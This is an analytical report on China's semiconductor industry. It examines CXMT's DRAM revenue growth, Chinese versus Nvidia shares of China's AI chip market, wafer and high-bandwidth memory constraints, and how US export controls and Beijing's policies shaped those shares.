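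CXMT makes DRAM, the working memory of computers and phones. When IC Insights made its sceptical memory forecast in 2020, CXMT had a few thousand employees, while Micron and SK Hynix each had well over 30,000. CXMT's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 118.7 billion yuan. The research firm Counterpoint puts CXMT's share of world DRAM revenue at 9%, up from 5% a year earlier (박, 2026, *中 CXMT, 3분기 D램 점유율 9%…1년 만에 두 배 가까이 성장*).

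Much of that revenue comes from a worldwide shortage that has quickly driven up prices. I-Connect007's *Price Rally Drives 4Q25 DRAM Revenue Up 29.4%* reports that the research firm TrendForce expected conventional DRAM to cost 90–95% more in the first quarter of 2026 than in the previous quarter. The table compares CXMT's growth with Counterpoint's figures for the market, some of which come from 凤凰网's *全球DRAM营收同比暴增369%* (2026).

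| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | Multiple of a year earlier |
|---|---|
| CXMT | 7.1 |
| DDR (standard memory for computers and servers) | 6 |
| LPDDR (low-power memory, mostly for phones) | nearly 5 |
| High-bandwidth memory | nearly 2 |
| Whole DRAM market | 4.7 |

CXMT's revenue grew about one and a half times as much as the whole market's. That comparison overstates its relative growth, because high-bandwidth memory lowered the market average and CXMT sells mainly DDR and LPDDR. Its revenue grew only about 20–40% more than the market for those products.

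If the market's growth in DDR and LPDDR came entirely from higher prices, CXMT's output would have earned about 20–24 billion yuan at the prices of a year earlier, instead of 118.7 billion. The true figure is probably somewhat higher, because volume grew too. Even 20 billion yuan a quarter is about $12 billion a year, more than the $7.6 billion of chips that all Chinese-owned chipmakers together produced in 2019, by IC Insights' count.

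CXMT has become better at making memory. It told investors that it was getting more chips from each wafer and using more of its capacity (곽, 2026, *中 CXMT, 3분기 매출 600%대 급증 전망…최대 4000억 자사주 매입*). It has also moved from DDR4 to the newer DDR5 standard. But its gross margin of 89.5% comes far more from the memory shortage than from its efficiency, and it remains behind in high-bandwidth memory.

CXMT's share has also stopped rising for now. Its revenue grew by 19% between the second and third quarters, while revenue across the whole DRAM market grew by 24.5%, according to Evertiq's *DRAM revenue jumps 24.5% as cloud giants keep ordering* (2026). Counterpoint reports that CXMT's share slipped from 10% to 9% and expects more pressure as competitors ship their latest high-bandwidth memory.

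IC Insights' forecast, which runs until 2030, was about whether China could come close to meeting its own memory needs. China bought over 30% of the world's chips in 2022. If it buys a similar share of DRAM, CXMT could cover at most about 30% of Chinese demand, even if it exported nothing. That is well short of China's needs, but CXMT is now much larger than the tiny producer IC Insights described in 2020.

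CXMT's rise is a good reason not to apply the national average to every kind of chip, but it is weaker evidence that the controls helped. The company began production in 2019 and could buy American tools until the rules tightened around the start of 2025. By then it already had about 5% of the world market, and it probably built much of its current capacity with those tools.

Success in memory also does not carry over directly to AI processors. Triolo expects Chinese toolmakers to apply what they learn in memory factories to processors, but he describes memory as somewhat easier to make. IC Insights thought Chinese companies would need decades to compete in other kinds of chips. Choosing CXMT as the example involves some hindsight, because a forecaster in 2020 would have had to pick it out from all the other Chinese chip projects before knowing which would succeed.

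## What China's AI chip supply shows so far

Chinese suppliers now ship about half of the AI chips sold in China, counted in units. In 2025 they shipped 1.65 million of roughly 4 million AI cards, or 41%, according to figures from the research firm IDC in Khaleej Times' *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of local market* (2026). In the first half of 2026, Huawei had 28% and the next four Chinese suppliers had a combined 19%, according to TechNode's *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026). The total Chinese share was therefore between 47% and 66%, since smaller Chinese firms also sold chips and Nvidia had 34%. China's share of its whole chip market rose much more slowly, by only 3.3 percentage points in eleven years.

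Banks have published similar figures, but not all of them measure the same thing. In its summary of an industry conference, Goldman Sachs forecast that domestic chips would pass 50% of shipments in 2026, according to DIGITIMES's *中國AI晶片加速自主化 2026年本土方案比重望突破50%* (2026). A day later, DIGITIMES reported in an English headline that the share was already above 50% (Li, 2026, *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*).

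Morgan Stanley put the domestic share at 33% in 2024 and expected it to reach 76% by 2030, according to index.vn's *Morgan Stanley forecasts China will self-supply about 76% of AI GPU chips*. This looks like a share of spending, because the bank's 2030 figures of $51 billion and $67 billion give that ratio. Another Morgan Stanley report, *China's AI Accelerators*, puts the 2030 share at 86%.

Chinese firms' current share of their home market is probably much lower than half by value. Zhang cites a Chinese think tank's estimate that China supplied 6% of the world's AI chips in the first half of 2026 and accounted for 20–30% of world demand. Even if Chinese firms had exported nothing, they would have met only 20–30% of China's demand.

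Forecasters have also overestimated how fast Nvidia would lose market share in China. In December 2025 the brokerage Bernstein expected Nvidia's share to fall to 8% in 2026 and Huawei's to reach about 50%, according to TMTPost's *Nvidia Share of China AI‑Chip Market to Shrink to 8% by 2026* (2025). IDC's figures for the first half of 2026 were 34% for Nvidia and 28% for Huawei. Bernstein may have counted differently, but its estimate of Nvidia's 2025 share, 54%, was almost the same as IDC's 55%.

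### Share and quantity

The domestic share of China's AI chip supply can rise without Chinese firms making more chips. Suppose they make 100 chips a year and imports fall from 400 to 100. The domestic share rises from 20% to 50%, while total supply falls 60%, from 500 chips to 200. If each Chinese chip has half the computing power of an imported one, the domestic share of computing power after the fall in imports is only a third.

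China's actual market changed differently. Radar Digital's *Nvidia falls to 34% in China and Huawei reaches 28%* (2026) gives IDC's growth rates for the two main types of AI chip, which can be used to roughly reconstruct the market in the preceding half-years.

| Units shipped in China | First half 2025 | Second half 2025 | First half 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 1.21 million | 0.99 million | 0.68 million |
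| Huawei | just over 0.3 million | about 0.5 million | 0.57 million |
| All suppliers | 1.90 million | 2.1 million | 2.01 million |
| Nvidia's share | 64% | 47% | 34% |

Total shipments rose by about 5% over the year to the first half of 2026. Nvidia's fell by more than 500,000, while those of its competitors, which include the American firm AMD, nearly doubled. The competitors' combined share rose from 36% to 66%. Because Nvidia sold less, their share would have risen to about 50% even if they had sold no more than a year earlier. So roughly half of the increase came from Nvidia's lost sales and half from its competitors' growth, nearly all of it from Chinese firms.

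Huawei's AI chip shipments almost doubled between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, but most of the increase came in the second half of 2025. Shipments then grew by only about an eighth in the first half of 2026.

It is harder to tell whether China's supply of computing power grew. 凤凰网's *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026) points out that IDC doesn't say which products make up Nvidia's 34% share, or whether they include its advanced B200 and B300 chips. Earlier in 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, put the company's share in China at zero. He was probably talking about direct sales of Nvidia's main data-centre chips, while IDC seems to count more products or more routes into the country.

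IDC's count of 812,000 Huawei chips for 2025 is about twice the median case in McGuire's forecast and just above his high case. At its first-half pace, Huawei would ship about 1.14 million in 2026, slightly more than his median of one million. On his assumptions about Nvidia's output and the power of each chip, Huawei's chips would still provide only about 5% of the computing power of Nvidia's in 2025 and a little over 2% in 2026, so his underestimate for 2025 makes little difference to the gap.

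His figures for 2027 depend on Huawei's plans, which the company has since brought forward. Ma (2026) reports in *China's chip push gains momentum as breakthroughs spread* that Huawei now expects its Ascend 960DT in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters earlier than planned. That would add to Huawei's computing power in 2027 if SMIC can make the chip in volume. Epoch AI still expects Huawei's chips to trail Nvidia's by three to four years through 2030, partly because Nvidia can use finer manufacturing processes.

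### Wafers and yields

Chinese AI chipmakers now have plenty of customers. Huawei expects about $12 billion of AI chip revenue in 2026, up from $7.5 billion, based on existing orders, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue*. Huawei aims to make about 750,000 of its new Ascend 950PR chips, too few to meet demand, and the chip's price has risen by about 20%. Part of the demand comes from DeepSeek, which optimised its V4 model for Huawei's chips before releasing it in April 2026.

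Manufacturing now limits China's AI chip supply. Goldman Sachs estimates that China was short of 92% of the wafers it needed at 7 nanometres and finer in 2025, according to Financial News' *China's 10-Year Semiconductor Self-Reliance Battle* (2026). It expects the shortage to fall to 34% in 2035, with supply of 410,000 wafers a month and demand of 619,000. Its forecast growth rates of 46% a year for supply and 17% for demand imply that supply in 2025 was about 9,000 wafers a month and demand about 129,000.

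A domestic wafer supply of 8% can coexist with a 41% share of AI chips for several reasons. Advanced wafers also go into phones and other devices, and Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) note in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* that Chinese phone brands such as Xiaomi and Oppo have their processors made at TSMC. Market shares also cover only the chips that buyers got, whereas demand can include chips they wanted but couldn't buy. And IDC counts chips by brand, so an Ascend chip counts as Chinese even if TSMC made its silicon.

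Goldman's implied figure for 2025 is also low compared with most estimates of capacity.

| Source | What it counts | Wafers a month |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and colleagues | SMIC, 7 nm and finer | 45,000 at the end of 2025; 60,000 in 2026; 80,000 in 2027 |
| Tom's Hardware | 22 nm and finer | 30,000–50,000 in 2025; at least 50,000–60,000 in 2026 |
| Morgan Stanley, from index.vn | China, 12 nm and finer | 8,000 in 2023; 20,000 in 2027; 50,000 in 2030 |
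| Goldman Sachs, from Financial News | China, 7 nm and finer | about 9,000 in 2025 (implied); 410,000 in 2035 |

Poor yields might explain part of the difference. Goldman expects SMIC's yield, the share of chips that work, to be 23% in 2026, 50% in 2030 and 75% in 2035. If Goldman's supply figure of 9,000 wafers already excludes failed chips, SMIC would have to process about 40,000 wafers at a 23% yield, which is close to Patel and colleagues' estimate. Morgan Stanley's figures are much lower and hard to reconcile with either.

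AI chips need few of these wafers. Wccftech's *Morgan Stanley Guts SMIC's Huawei AI GPU Revenue By More Than 50%* reports a Morgan Stanley estimate that SMIC would make 7,000 wafers a month in 2025, mainly for Ascend chips, with a yield of 30% by the end of the year. Each wafer has room for about sixty Ascend dies (the separate pieces of silicon cut from a wafer). At that yield, a year's wafers would provide about 1.5 million good dies, enough for about 750,000 Ascend 910C chips, which use two dies each. Patel and colleagues say SMIC gave Ascend only a small part of its capacity because phone processors, which are smaller and easier to make without defects, were better business.

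If Goldman's growth rates held steady, the wafer shortage would still be about 78% in 2030, when Morgan Stanley expects China to supply 76–86% of its own AI chips. Both forecasts could be right if AI chips get priority over phones. But new capacity would take time to show up in sales. JP Morgan estimates that SMIC needs about eight months to turn a blank wafer into a packaged Ascend chip, compared with about three months for similar processes at TSMC.

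### High-bandwidth memory

In September 2025 Patel and colleagues thought that memory supply, not SMIC's production, would soon limit Huawei's AI chip output. Chinese companies had stockpiled about 13 million stacks of foreign high-bandwidth memory, enough for 1.6 million Ascend 910Cs. Samsung delivered seven million of these stacks in the month between the US announcing memory controls in December 2024 and enforcing them. Patel and colleagues expected the stockpile to run out by the end of 2025 and CXMT to make about two million stacks in 2026, enough for only 250,000–300,000 chips.

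Huawei shipped 572,000 chips in the first six months of 2026 alone, so the shortage of high-bandwidth memory cut output less than Patel and colleagues predicted. The reason is unclear, but their forecast assumed no smuggling, and the stock of foreign memory may have lasted longer than expected. Huawei has also developed its own high-bandwidth memory with CXMT, and its newer chips may need fewer stacks than the 910C.

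The shortage hasn't gone away, though. Goldman expects CXMT to be able to meet only 40% of China's demand for high-bandwidth memory by 2028. It also puts CXMT two to three generations behind Samsung and SK Hynix and thinks the gap is unlikely to narrow much soon.

### How Chinese the chips are

Most of the Ascend chips sold in 2024 and 2025 may have contained dies made by TSMC. Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million dies from TSMC, well above the two million usually reported. They put Huawei's output at 507,000 Ascends in 2024 and 805,000 in 2025. At two dies per 910C and one per 910B, those chips needed between 2.0 and 2.2 million dies. The TSMC dies could in principle have covered all of them, although SMIC also made some of the dies used.

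If every Huawei chip shipped in 2025 contained TSMC dies, Chinese firms both designed and manufactured at most 21% of the AI chips sold in China that year, instead of 41%. Any Huawei chips made with SMIC dies would raise that figure, and other Chinese designers' use of foreign foundries would lower it.

Patel and colleagues expected the TSMC stock to run out by about June 2026. Huawei planned to ship the SMIC-made 950PR at full scale only in the second half of the year, so Huawei's first-half sales may still have drawn on the TSMC stock. Shipments from the second half of 2026 onwards will be a better test of what China can make by itself.

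SMIC still depends on foreign machines to make its own chips. Goldman notes that Chinese foundries still rely on ASML for advanced lithography. The 35% share of Chinese-made tools that Wang reports is a poor guide to advanced chipmaking because it covers all kinds of factories, including those that make simple chips. In May 2026, the chip designer MetaX began mass production of an AI chip made with what it calls an entirely domestic process. That probably means a Chinese factory made the chip, not that every machine in the factory was Chinese.

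Huawei is trying to reduce both this dependence and SMIC's hold on production. According to Patel and colleagues, the company spent $7.3 billion on chipmaking tools in 2024, up from almost nothing in 2022, which made it the world's fourth-largest buyer. It uses some of the machines in its own factories and takes others apart to copy them. Gaps in the controls helped, because Japan and the Netherlands often matched new American rules months later or not at all, so Chinese firms could rush to order years' worth of equipment.

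### Why the share rose

US controls explain part of the shift, because they kept Nvidia's best chips out of China. Individual US licensing decisions also affected the domestic share. In 2025, when Washington let Nvidia resume selling the H20, a weaker chip designed to comply with the controls, TrendForce raised its forecast of the foreign share of China's AI chip purchases from 42% to 49%.

By 2026 American permission was no longer enough to get Nvidia's H200 chips into China in large numbers. Washington eased its licensing policy for the H200 in January and had approved sales to ten Chinese companies by May. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, pressed his staff to speed up approvals, according to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. Yet in July Kessler told Congress that very few H200s had reached China or Hong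 Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*).

American licences required buyers to use Nvidia's chips inside China, but Beijing told its technology companies to keep Nvidia hardware for their operations abroad. James (2026) reports in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that Beijing let in the first deliveries in August under case-by-case licences, but most of each company's allowance had to stay outside the mainland.

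By early November about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong without Beijing's approval for large-scale import, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. Chinese chips have yet to match the H200, so the stockpile held more computing power than all the chips Huawei shipped in the first half of the year. Beijing was giving up this computing power to protect its own suppliers.

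On 17 November Nvidia reported $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China in the quarter to 25 October and said it had stopped shipping the chips. It gave no reason, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). The reported stockpile of 600,000 chips is hard to reconcile with those sales, which would work out to only $4,000 per chip. Nvidia may have sold some of the chips in other quarters or not yet sold them, or the stockpile estimate, which comes from two unnamed people, may be too high.

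Chinese companies would buy more from Nvidia if they could. By the end of October, a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan on the unofficial market, about three times the price a year earlier. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have also ordered more than three million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, which are less powerful and comply with US rules. The orders are worth over $35 billion at list price, nearly three times Huawei's expected AI chip revenue for 2026. If Beijing lets those cards in and IDC counts them, Chinese chipmakers' market share could fall sharply even while Huawei makes more chips than ever.

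Beijing's purchasing rules account for some of domestic chips' market share, but their effect is hard to separate from that of the American controls, which made them easier to impose. Many of the local-government data centres built in 2025 came with implicit instructions to buy Chinese chips. By July 2026 Beijing was also directly pressing AI companies to use more local chips, according to Liu (2026), in *China chip substitution accelerates as chill effect looms*.

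Subsidies probably don't explain the sudden rise, since Beijing had been funding chipmakers for many years before the rise began. But they helped pay for the factories that could make more chips when Nvidia's sales fell. The AI boom raised demand for every supplier's chips, so it can explain why Huawei sold more, but not why Nvidia sold fewer.

Patel and colleagues give the most explicit estimate of what would have happened without controls. In their scenario, Huawei would have enough memory to make more than five million 910Cs in 2026, instead of about 300,000. That baseline of 300,000 has already proved too low, so the controls' true effect is probably smaller than they estimate. The scenario also models supply rather than comparing China's industry with a similar one that faced no controls. It assumes that Chinese customers would buy all those chips, although without controls they could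 have bought Nvidia's best products instead. The controls may well have reduced the number of AI chips China could make while raising Chinese suppliers' share of its market.

New American rules are also pushing Chinese developers towards domestic chips. In late November, Washington extended its restrictions to some overseas data centres that supply computing power to Chinese companies, according to Chen's *Chinese chipmakers, AI model companies urged to join hands* (2026). Leading Chinese developers responded by saying they would adopt Huawei's and Alibaba's chips faster, according to a brokerage note cited in Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Chip Stocks Rally as US Export Curbs Spur Demand*. Losing access to foreign chips prompted this decision, so it is odd that the brokerage sees it as a shift from necessity to active choice. Investors expect Huawei's capacity to rise from tens of thousands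 of its newest chips a month to more than 100,000, and perhaps several hundred thousand. Huawei already shipped about 95,000 AI chips of all kinds a month in the first half of 2026, so only the upper end of that range would be a large increase.
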